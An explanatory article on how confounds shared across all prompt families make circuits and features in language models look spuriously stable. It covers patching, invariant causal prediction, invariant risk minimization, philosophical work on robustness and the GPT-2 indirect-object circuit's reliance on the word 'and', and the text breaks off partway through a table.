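# Spurious stability of circuits and features caused by confounds shared across prompt sets

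## Circuits, features and the argument from stability across prompts

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers reverse-engineer trained models, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Most of them study language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and predict what comes next. A typical finding is that some part of the model has a particular role, for example that certain components find the name that completes a sentence, or that a pattern of activity represents toxic language.

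Researchers usually check such a finding on more than one set of prompts. A prompt family is a set from one template or source, so it amounts to one test condition. A finding that stays the same across families shows invariance, which suggests that the part is a real mechanism rather than an accident of phrasing. But the families may share a property that nobody thought to vary, such as a word, a position, a layout or a source corpus. If that property could itself explain the finding, it is a shared confound. Invariance that holds only because every family has the confound is spurious invariance.

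### Parts of a language model, and how researchers test them

A language model cuts its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a long list of numbers, a vector. It then revises these vectors layer by layer. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the update at layer l is

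h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of the attention heads and f(l) that of the feed-forward sublayer. The running total is the residual stream. Every part of the model takes its input from this stream and adds its output back to it, so later parts can use what earlier parts left there. An attention head moves information between tokens: at each position it assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, and brings over a weighted mixture of their contents. The feed-forward sublayer works on one token at a time. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits into probabilities.

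A model's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A component is any part that researchers can measure or alter separately, such as an attention head, a layer's output or a connection between two parts. A feature is a direction in the activations that a researcher claims represents a property of the input, such as the text being in French. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes heads and neurons, which are coordinates of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that supposedly carries out a task.

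Researchers use two tools to find features, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict a label chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its training balances reconstruction error against a penalty on feature activity. Researchers use sparse autoencoders because models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Both tools yield correlations. For example, a probe that identifies French text shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

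Researchers get causal evidence by intervening on a model's components. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another prompt. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and on the same sentence about Italy, then repeats the France run with one component's activation taken from the Italy run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component matters. Patching from the France run into the Italy run tests whether the component is enough by itself to make the model answer Paris.

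To judge a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define this faithfulness as

f(C, N) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the circuit and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. The behaviour is measured by m, usually the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose m is 3 for the full network, −1 with everything ablated and 2 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network on this measure, and 0 means it matches the fully ablated one.

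To compare two circuits, researchers commonly count connections. Circuit overlap, or the Jaccard index, is

J(C₁, C₂) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. It is a stricter figure than it looks: two circuits of 100 connections with 60 in common have an overlap of 60/140, about 0.43.

Faithfulness scores can favour the worse of two circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared equally sized circuits from four automatic discovery methods, using a version of faithfulness that scores the whole output distribution. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher score reproduced the model's answers less well on fresh prompts. A circuit can also score well in every prompt family because it combines two circuits. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit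 Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed equal numbers of addition problems and prompts that place objects in lettered boxes, say a key in one and a rose in another, and leave the model to name what a given box holds. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the one circuit they found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

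### The argument from stability

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A real mechanism for a task operates wherever the task appears.
2. An accident of wording varies from one prompt family to another.
3. This component appears in all the families.
4. So this component is the mechanism, or part of it.

Almost no one states the argument this plainly, but its parts are easy to find. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, hold that the scientific validity of circuit findings depends on their stability, and they report that small changes to the input data produce very different circuits. Mueller and colleagues use six wordings for each arithmetic problem in their benchmark "to ensure we are isolating robust behavior". *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) trains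 a classifier of attention patterns on one prompt template, finds that its accuracy stays above 97% on three others, and concludes from only four templates that the signal is "prompt-agnostic".

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. It assumes that a circuit should stay the same under small edits to the data "if it encodes the concept". The method deletes examples at random, reruns circuit discovery on the rest, repeats this many times, and keeps only the components on which the runs agree. This guarantees, with high confidence, that those components would survive any insertion, deletion or substitution of up to r examples, where r depends on the deletion rate and the required level of agreement. Deleting 90% of examples each time and requiring 95% agreement gives r = 5.

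This works up to a point. In an image classifier's circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept a neuron for teeth and dropped one for birds, and the certified circuits held up better than ordinary ones on unfamiliar kinds of images. But the method could drop the bird neuron only because it appeared in the circuit for some samples and not others. If every photograph had contained a bird, the runs could have included the bird neuron as consistently as the teeth neuron, and replacing five images in a large dataset would do little to change that.

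The weak premise is the one about accidents of wording, because it holds only for accidents that differ between prompt families. When the families share an accident, the premise can fail completely, as an invented example shows. A researcher wants to know how a model names capital cities, and suspects that a certain attention head picks out the country in the prompt. The researcher tests this with three families of prompts, and nobody thinks to try a fourth prompt.

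| Prompt | If the head picks out the country | If the head picks out the last capitalised word |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | France | France |
| The government of France sits in the city of | France | France |
| Travellers to France often begin in its capital, | France | France |
| The capital of France, as Maria knows, is (untested) | France | Maria |

The head appears in all three tested families. Patching in its activation from a prompt about Japan always moves the answer from Paris towards Tokyo. Faithfulness can be excellent and overlap close to 1. But these results don't support one description of the head over the other, because the country is always the last capitalised word, and testing more families of the same kind cannot distinguish the two descriptions.

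Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make the general point that if the sentiment and topic of a text always change together in the data, no method can recover either one separately from that data. Patching doesn't solve this problem, even though it is a causal experiment. It shows that altering a component changes the output, on average, over the tested prompts, but not what the component responds to or what it does on other prompts. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its experiments, which seems fair.

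### Three ways of being wrong

If the old description of the head fails on the sentence with Maria in it, the exact mistake depends on what the head actually does.

If the head attends to Maria, it matters, and ablating it on the original prompts does damage performance, but the researcher has misdescribed its function. It fetches the last capitalised word, and other components keep the model's answer right when that word isn't a country. This mistake is easy to make because knowing that a head is present tells the researcher little about what it does. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They found that the heads received systematically different signals across groups of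 differently built prompts, which a list of the heads that recur in every group would not show.

Or the head may do nothing on the new sentence, while other heads produce Paris. In that case the description was correct but incomplete. The head does pick out countries, but only when no other name follows, so the mechanism is real but works only where the confound is present. Rai, Geva and Yao measured a similar effect in Qwen2.5-7B, using their box prompts. A circuit they found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only on questions about the first object would have given a high score to a circuit that covers only part of the task.

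Confounds can cause worse errors with features. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active on France, Japan and Brazil in every family will probably be labelled "country". If it is also active on Maria, the label is false, because the feature tracks the confound rather than the named concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A recurring cue word can be represented with a few active features, while the many ways of expressing the same reasoning would take many, so the sparsity penalty favours representing the cue word. A feature that encodes only that word can still separate reasoning from other text.

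The worry applies to some published claims of stability. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features behind probes for toxicity, sentiment and reasoning. The features that best predict a probe's output recur across prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature would, which the paper interprets as "a canonical mechanistic core". But for toxicity and sentiment, where the recurrence is strongest, it comes from a small set of features tied to particular words. Recurrence alone cannot show whether the model represents toxicity this way or the toxic prompts merely had some words in common.

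### Circuits that visibly change, and models that take shortcuts

Spurious invariance is easy to confuse with template dependence, which is nearly its opposite. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the noun) in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost zero overlap between the groups. Rai, Geva and Yao tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task and found only 43 in which each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other. Such results complicate the idea that each task has one circuit, but they do show the instability. Spurious invariance is not visible in this way, because every comparison suggests that the circuit is stable.

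Structural differences between circuits can also mislead. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure but worked on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Overlap is also a crude measure of whether circuits transfer. In Rai, Geva and Yao's 136 pairs, median overlap was 0.54 where circuits transferred both ways and 0.45 where they transferred neither way.

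Spurious invariance also differs from a shortcut that the model itself has learned. If the model gets the sentence about Maria wrong because it relies on the last capitalised word, then an explanation based on that reliance is correct, and the flaw is in the model. Spurious invariance is a flaw in the evidence for an explanation, and it can occur even when the model performs the task perfectly.

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, has clear cases of flawed models, along with a formal definition of what it is for a model to use one circuit across inputs. Sun treats a task as a probability distribution over inputs and outputs, and divides it into subtasks, for instance additions sorted by the number of digits in each operand. For each subtask s, every connection e gets a score

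c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

where L is a performance measure. The complete set of scores is a "soft circuit", which grades connections by importance instead of ruling them in or out. Sun compares two soft circuits by the rank correlation K of their scores. The model is ε-circuit stable if, for every way of dividing up the task in a given collection, the average K between two randomly drawn subtasks is above ε (strictly, the lowest such average must exceed it).

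By this measure, the model Gemma-2-2b is unstable on addition. Its soft circuits for 64 combinations of digit lengths fell into about five clusters, which separated problems with the longer number first from problems with the longer number second. Accuracy also differed between a combination and its reverse, in some cases by more than 20%. The circuits reflected the model's failure to learn that the order of the operands is irrelevant. Another model, phi-1.5, used different circuits for expressions made of "not" and a truth value depending on whether they contained parentheses, even though parentheses don't change the value of such expressions. Adding them cut the model's performance by 40%. But Sun does not treat stability as good in itself. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a model that handles them correctly should use different circuits.

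In both studies, Sun chose the divisions by hand, using prior knowledge of arithmetic and logic. The definition requires some such choice because it applies only to a given collection of divisions. A model can therefore be ε-circuit stable on every division in the collection but unstable on one left out.

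## Why adding prompt families does not remove a confound they all share

Suppose a researcher measures how strongly a component affects a model's output in several prompt families. The measurement in family k is

m(k) = b·r + g·c(k) + noise

Here r is the task relation (for example, the prompt asks for a country's capital) and c(k) is the confound (the country is also the last capitalised word). Each is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The task relation contributes b, which the researcher wants to know, and the confound contributes g. Every family is a version of the task, so r is always 1.

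Averaging over K families gives b, plus g times the share of families with the confound, plus the average noise. If the noise is independent across families, its average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. If every family has the confound (c(k) = 1 for all k), the confound still contributes g, so the average converges to b + g as the researcher adds families.

Suppose the true effect is b = 0.2, a confound shared by every prompt family adds g = 0.7, and the noise across families has a standard deviation of 0.2. The average estimate will be near 0.9 whether the researcher tests four families or a hundred, but the standard error falls from 0.1 to 0.02. With a hundred families, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to 0.94, which makes the estimate look precise but excludes the true effect. Adding more families cannot separate b from g, because any two values that add up to 0.9 fit the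 data equally well, including b = 0.9 with g = 0, and b = 0 with g = 0.9.

If the researcher adds one family without the confound, it gives a measurement near 0.2, and the gap of 0.7 between it and the others is an estimate of g. But the researcher has to look at that family separately, because the average of the ten confounded families and the new one is still about 0.84. The finding would also pass a rule that it must hold in 90% of families, since it holds in ten out of eleven.

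A Bayes factor is the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another, and it multiplies the odds between them. Suppose one hypothesis is that the task relation produces the whole effect (b = 0.9, g = 0), and the other is that the confound produces most of it (b = 0.2, g = 0.7). In a family with the confound, both hypotheses predict readings centred on 0.9 with the same spread. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1 for any reading, and even a thousand such families would not change the odds. In a family without the confound, the first hypothesis predicts 0.9 and the second predicts 0.2. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a reading of 0.2 favours the second hypothesis by about 460 to 1.

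Repeated success is evidence that the component has some effect. Each reading of 0.9 has a Bayes factor of about 25,000 against the hypothesis that it has none. But a researcher can easily mistake this justified confidence that the component does something for confidence in a particular description of what it does.

### How the families come about

If each family has the confound independently with probability p, then all K have it with probability p^K. For ten families, this is about 0.60 when p is 0.95 and about 0.001 when p is 0.5. Getting it below 5% takes 59 families when p is 0.95 and five when p is 0.5. A researcher therefore gains much more from choosing families in a way that lowers p than from adding more families.

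Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume independence. Someone who writes ten templates in an afternoon will probably repeat some habits in all of them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that such a habit puts the confound in every family, and that otherwise each family has it independently with probability 0.5. The chance that all K families share it is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5^K, which never falls below 0.3. Paraphrasing one set of prompts adds especially little variety, because a good paraphrase keeps the original content, including any confound in it.

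### Why patching does not solve the problem

As the capital-city example showed, even a causal experiment like activation patching can leave a shared confound in place. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a component's activation on prompt x is

a(x) = u·r(x) + v·c(x)

where r(x) is now the value of whatever the task depends on and c(x) is the value of the confound. Patching in the activation from another prompt, x′, changes it by

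a(x′) − a(x) = u·[r(x′) − r(x)] + v·[c(x′) − c(x)]

If c has the same value in both prompts, the last term is zero, however large v is. Researchers pair prompts that differ in only one respect so that everything else cancels and they can measure u, but the cancellation also hides any response the component has to c.

The problem is more serious when the component combines the two properties. Suppose it is active only when r and c are both present, so that a = w·r·c. With c fixed at 1, patching changes the activation by w·[r(x′) − r(x)], just as it would if the component computed r alone.

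| r | c | Component computing r | Component computing "r and c" | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | active | active | yes |
| 0 | 1 | inactive | inactive | yes |
| 1 | 0 | active | inactive | no |
| 0 | 0 | inactive | inactive | no |

The tested rows also fit two other rules, which differ from these in the bottom row. With three constant properties instead of one, the number of yes-or-no rules that fit rises from 4 to 16,384. Researchers reasonably ignore most of these rules, which would be absurd descriptions of an attention head. But "r and c" is not absurd, and the word "and" in the usual prompts for indirect object identification is such a constant. A crossed design, which varies r and c separately, tests the missing rows.

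When a confound changes with the task variable, its effect does not cancel. For example, replacing France with Japan changes both the country and the last capitalised word, so the researcher measures the sum of the two effects, as in the first calculation.

Ablation has similar problems. Replacing an activation with its average over the prompts leaves the constant part in place, so the experiment cannot detect that part's effect. Setting the activation to zero removes the constant part along with everything else, so the researcher can't tell how much of the damage each part caused.

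### Which claims each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues give a general account of such limits using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association: activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
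| Intervention: altering the activations alters how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual: on one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have caused refusal in that case | The same is true of other prompts |

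Even the strongest evidence in the table does not extend to other prompts without a further model of how the system works, so a researcher cannot rule out a shared confound just by moving to a stronger kind of evidence. Joshi and colleagues distinguish evidence of the wrong kind from evidence that is of the right kind but fits several explanations. A patching result with a shared confound can fall into the second category. Their analogy is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up do not, and presumably no number of further weighings would.

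They also conclude that a label such as "honesty" describes a feature only relative to the contrasts used to test it.

In their pilot study, circuit discovery papers had the highest share of claims worded more strongly than the method could support, averaging 64% per paper against 35% for applied work. Language models did most of the classification and agreed with one another only moderately, so this ranking is only suggestive.

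### A method that returns nothing when variety is lacking

Statisticians have a formal version of the idea that causes are stable, and it is far more cautious than the informal argument. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with a target variable Y and a list of possible causes. They have data from several environments, meaning different experimental conditions or sources, which correspond to prompt families here. They assume that some subset S* of the listed variables determines Y by the same rule in every environment:

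Y = μ + γ·X(S*) + ε

X(S*) stands for the variables in S*, μ and γ are constants, and ε is random noise. The noise must have the same distribution in every environment and be independent of the variables in S*. Everything else can change in any way between environments. In a linear system without hidden confounders, the direct causes of Y meet this condition as long as no environment interferes with Y itself.

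The method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. For every subset of the listed variables, including the empty one, test whether it predicts Y by the same rule, with the same spread of errors, in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail, at a chosen error rate α such as 5%.
3. Return only the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

With probability at least 1 − α, every returned variable is in S*. This is because S* passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, it is one of the remaining subsets, so a variable outside S* cannot belong to all of them.

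Let Y be the output of the attention head from the capital-city example, and let the listed variables be the country and the last capitalised word. These always coincide in the three original families. The subset containing only the country passes, and so does the subset containing only the last capitalised word. The method of Peters and colleagues returns only the variables that all passing subsets share. These two subsets share none, so it returns nothing. A researcher using the informal argument would test the country, see that it passes, and report it.

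Suppose the researcher adds the family with Maria, and the head does track countries. The last capitalised word then fails on its own, while the country passes, both alone and as part of the pair. The method still returns nothing if the empty subset also passes, which it does when the mix of countries is the same in every family. The empty subset fails only if the distribution of the head's output differs between families, for instance because one uses mostly European countries and another mostly Asian ones.

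Invariant causal prediction identifies no causes from a single environment, and when environments are very similar, many subsets of variables pass its invariance test. Peters and colleagues prove that adding environments never shrinks the set of causes the method could identify with unlimited data. But the set may not grow, and more copies of the same confounded family would leave it unchanged.

*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) points out that invariant causal prediction is so cautious that it often misses real causes, and that it must test 2^d subsets of d candidate causes. With 20 candidates, that is more than a million subsets.

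The method also offers no protection against a confound that nobody listed, though it does make researchers treat known rival explanations more rigorously. If the researcher never thinks of the last capitalised word, the method can return the country even though the head tracks capital letters, provided the mix of countries varies. This would not violate the guarantee, because the country does predict the output by a stable rule within the tested families.

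### Learning what is invariant

In a large model, we may not have a list of the relevant variables. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is an attempt to learn them. It trains a model to represent its inputs so that the same classifier is optimal in every environment. This is meant to remove shortcuts whose relation to the correct label changes between environments.

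Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method succeeds. In their setting, each environment supplies unlimited data, and some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while d others have one that varies between environments. In the linear case, the method recovers the right classifier if there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, it relies on the d varying features, and a classifier that uses only those can even do better in training than the right one. They expect d to be much larger than the number of environments in complex data.

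The threshold arises because a combination of features must satisfy one equation for each environment to look invariant, and it has one adjustable weight for each feature. With enough features, some combination will satisfy every equation. For example, suppose two equally noisy features have average strengths of 1 and 3 in one environment, and 3 and 1 in another. Each feature changes, but their average sum is 4 in both environments, so a classifier based on the sum looks invariant. A third environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would show that it isn't, but one with 2 and 2 would not, because the sum would still be 4.

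Varying every property on a checklist is not enough to rule out a shared confound, because a combination of those properties may stay fixed across prompt families. For example, a researcher might vary both the length of the prompts and the position of a name, counted from the start, but always leave the name three words from the end.

The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a classifier can nearly match the right one in the training environments but still behave like an ordinarily trained classifier in environments that are sufficiently different. The classifier's accuracy is almost zero where the shortcut's relation to the label is reversed.

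The practical version of invariant risk minimization, which relies on a linear simplification, can fail even with infinitely many environments, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* In one of their examples, a reliable signal disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while an unreliable signal disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. In a test environment where the unreliable signal disagrees 90% of the time, the practical version has an average loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal version.

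A recent application of invariant risk minimization is more encouraging. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted three types of shortcut in three datasets and trained text classifiers on top of DistilBERT, a small language model that they left unchanged. One shortcut was an inserted word that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but always indicated the wrong label in the test data. The method, which relies on such differences between training environments, beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. With the inserted words in Amazon book reviews, for example, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 67.2%. On data resembling the training set, the method was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ordinary training.

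Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the two environments differed. A small difference was often enough to help, and larger ones tended to help more. With no difference, the method reduces to ordinary training, so it would not have detected a word that matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, even though such a word is just as much a shortcut. The method worked with only two environments, which is consistent with the threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found, because each experiment had essentially one shortcut whose strength changed. But the experimenters knew what the shortcut was and made sure that it varied, whereas in the cases that matter most for interpretability, nobody has noticed the confound yet.

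### Robustness and its illusions

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher of science Wimsatt (1981) calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of reaching it. If each of m methods is wrong with probability p₀, and their errors are independent, they are all wrong together with probability p₀^m. Five methods that are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong together only 0.24% of the time. This is the same formula as p^K above, and it too fails when the errors are not independent. Wimsatt uses the term "illusory robustness" for cases where researchers wrongly presume that their methods are independent.

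Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that evolution can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. Biologists had built a dozen mathematical models of it, with many different simplifying assumptions, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on laboratory populations of flour beetles and found that group selection was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

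Wade reexamined the models and found five widespread assumptions. All five were false, and each on its own made group selection look weaker than it is. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so motive doesn't explain the bias. Wimsatt blames shared habits of thought, such as treating a group as just a collection of individuals. A thirteenth model built with the same habits would probably have given the same result as the other twelve.

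Independence is harder to define. Wimsatt took the term "robust" from the biologist Richard Levins, who had recommended comparing models that differ in their simplifications but share a core biological assumption. Orzack and Sober (1993) objected in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* that models sharing this core cannot be independent.

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that probabilistic independence is the wrong standard altogether. The central example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and he found the same motion with pollen from other plants and then with powdered minerals. These experiments were far from independent because they shared the liquid and much of the procedure, so a flaw in one would have made a flaw in the others more likely. Yet together with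 later experiments they became strong evidence that the motion comes from within the liquid.

Schupbach's explanation is that each experiment eliminated a rival hypothesis. Tests with pollen from other plants ruled out the unusual shape of the first grains as the cause, and tests with minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. On this account, a new test adds the right kind of diversity if we would expect the same result again under the favoured hypothesis but a different one under some surviving rival.

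This standard fits prompt families well and is consistent with the Bayes factors above. A new capital-city template may have completely different wording, but if the country is still the last capitalised word, the template does nothing to eliminate that rival explanation. "The capital of France, as Maria knows, is" adds only three words to the first prompt, but it can decide between the explanations because the last capitalised word is now "Maria".

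Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts Schupbach's account for experiments such as those on Brownian motion, but disputes it for many comparisons of theoretical models. If several epidemiological models agree that an intervention will eradicate a disease, the claim that it will does not explain their agreement unless we add that the models are adequate to detect whether it will.

Prompt families seem closer to the Brownian case, since researchers use them to take measurements on an actual network. But Harris also notes that explaining even a bathroom scale reading requires both the person's weight and a working scale. Similarly, if one discovery method finds the same circuit in every family, a quirk of the method could also explain the result, and adding families may never rule that out.

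*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to an earlier criticism by Harris, distinguishes a modest increase in confidence from high confidence. Only high confidence requires independence, which must be shown for every false assumption. A similar distinction seems right for prompts. Nearly every new family varies something, so it usually rules out some rival description and justifies slightly more confidence in the favoured one. But high confidence is unwarranted as long as a plausible rival has survived every family.

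### What stability does rule out

The three original capital-city families rule out several descriptions of the head. It can't just pick out the fourth word, because France is the third word in "Travellers to France often begin in its capital". The same prompt rules out a head that picks out the word after "of". The head also doesn't need the word "capital", which is missing from "The government of France sits in the city of". The families ruled out each explanation because they varied the property it relied on.

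A report that a component is stable across twenty families is therefore hard to interpret unless it lists how the families differed. The report should also include failures. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023), in a survey of the philosophical debate, observe that a result's fragility can sometimes be at least as valuable as its robustness. If the component stops working in the twenty-first family, the researcher can look for a property that the first twenty families shared and the new one lacks.

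## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 and the word "and"

One of the best-known circuits in interpretability is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* using fifteen templates. All fifteen joined the two names with "and", and the only repeated name was always the wrong answer. Later researchers varied each property and found that both mattered.

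### The task and the circuit

In the example, John is the giver and Mary is the recipient. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model implements a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names in the prompt (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
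3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attributed this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they found by working backwards from the output. For each head, they took its direct contribution to some later part of the model and replaced it with the contribution from another prompt, which had the same wording but three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head mattered. They sorted the heads into seven classes:

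| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from John |
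| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly do the name movers' work when those are ablated |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |

With everything outside the circuit ablated, the logit difference was still 87% of the full model's. But Wang and colleagues also reported that the circuit was incomplete. They searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences 3.09 apart, a gap nearly as large as the original logit difference. Evidently, something outside the circuit could produce much of the logit difference.

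### A signal called "positional"

The S-inhibition heads determine which name the name movers copy. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads send two signals. A token signal would steer the name movers away from the repeated name, such as "John", and a positional signal would steer them away from the name at a particular place in the prompt.

To separate the two, they ran the model on the original prompt but patched in the S-inhibition heads' output from an altered one. Suppose the original is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Replacing both names with random ones makes the token signal useless but leaves the positional signal intact. Swapping the first two names ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") keeps the token signal and inverts the positional one. Making Mary the giver without moving the first two names inverts both. By combining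 such changes they built six datasets, with these logit differences:

| Token signal | Original positional signal | Inverted positional signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model now prefers the wrong name. The six results fit a simple sum quite well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31·P + 0.99·T

P is 1 for the original positional signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. The positional signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference.

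The experiment is careful, and its numbers are still valid. But swapping "Mary and John" to "John and Mary" changes four things about the first "John" at once: its absolute position, its distance from the second "John", whether it is the first or second name in the sentence, and which side of "and" it is on. The experiment shows that at least one of these matters, but not which.

Wang and colleagues ruled out absolute position by patching from prompts with longer openings, which barely changed the logit difference, from 3.56 to 3.57. They then guessed that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions of the giver, but said they did not have a complete answer. The guess was reasonable, but the longer openings did not change the name order or the "and", so the experiment did not rule out explanations based on either of those.

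### What the fifteen templates have in common

The paper's appendix lists all the templates, and at first sight they are varied. Some begin with "Then", others with "While" or "After the lunch", and one begins "The [place] Mary and John went to". Some are one sentence long and others two. The model draws on a different pair of names each time, from a list of 100. Since each template also comes in both name orders, there are thirty prompt families in all. Yet every one of them

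- joins the two names with "and";
- mentions the giver twice and the recipient once;
- mentions the giver last, so that the last name before the blank is always the wrong answer;
- ends with "to".

This probably happened because "Mary and John" is the natural way to introduce two people in half a sentence. Someone writing a sixteenth template would likely have used "and" again.

The ablations could not have exposed the role of "and" either. Wang and colleagues replaced activations with averages over prompts from the same template. Since "and" is in the same place in all of those prompts, the averages still contained the information that it was there.

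### Replacing "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated the open question of what the positional signal is. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the attention layers and began with layer 5, which contains three of the four induction heads. Hundreds of features are active at the giver's second mention in at least one prompt. When the researchers removed these features one at a time, only three of the removals lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2.

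All three features are active on repeated words and depend on the word "and". Two of them matter when the giver is first mentioned before "and", and the third matters when the giver is first mentioned after it. The most important features in layers 3 and 6 were similar, which suggested that the supposedly positional signal marks whether the giver was first mentioned before or after "and".

Kissane and colleagues then tested the idea without sparse autoencoders, which was wise because the autoencoders' features had suggested it. They ran the model on ordinary prompts but replaced the attention output of layers 5 and 6, at the second mention of the giver, with the output from altered prompts. They measured how much of the logit difference remained, counting the normal value as 100% and the value after setting these outputs to zero as 0%.

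One experiment combined three changes. It replaced the names with random ones, put filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the giver. The other experiment changed a single word.

| | Three changes together | "and" becomes "alongside" |
|---|---|---|
| Names | changed | same |
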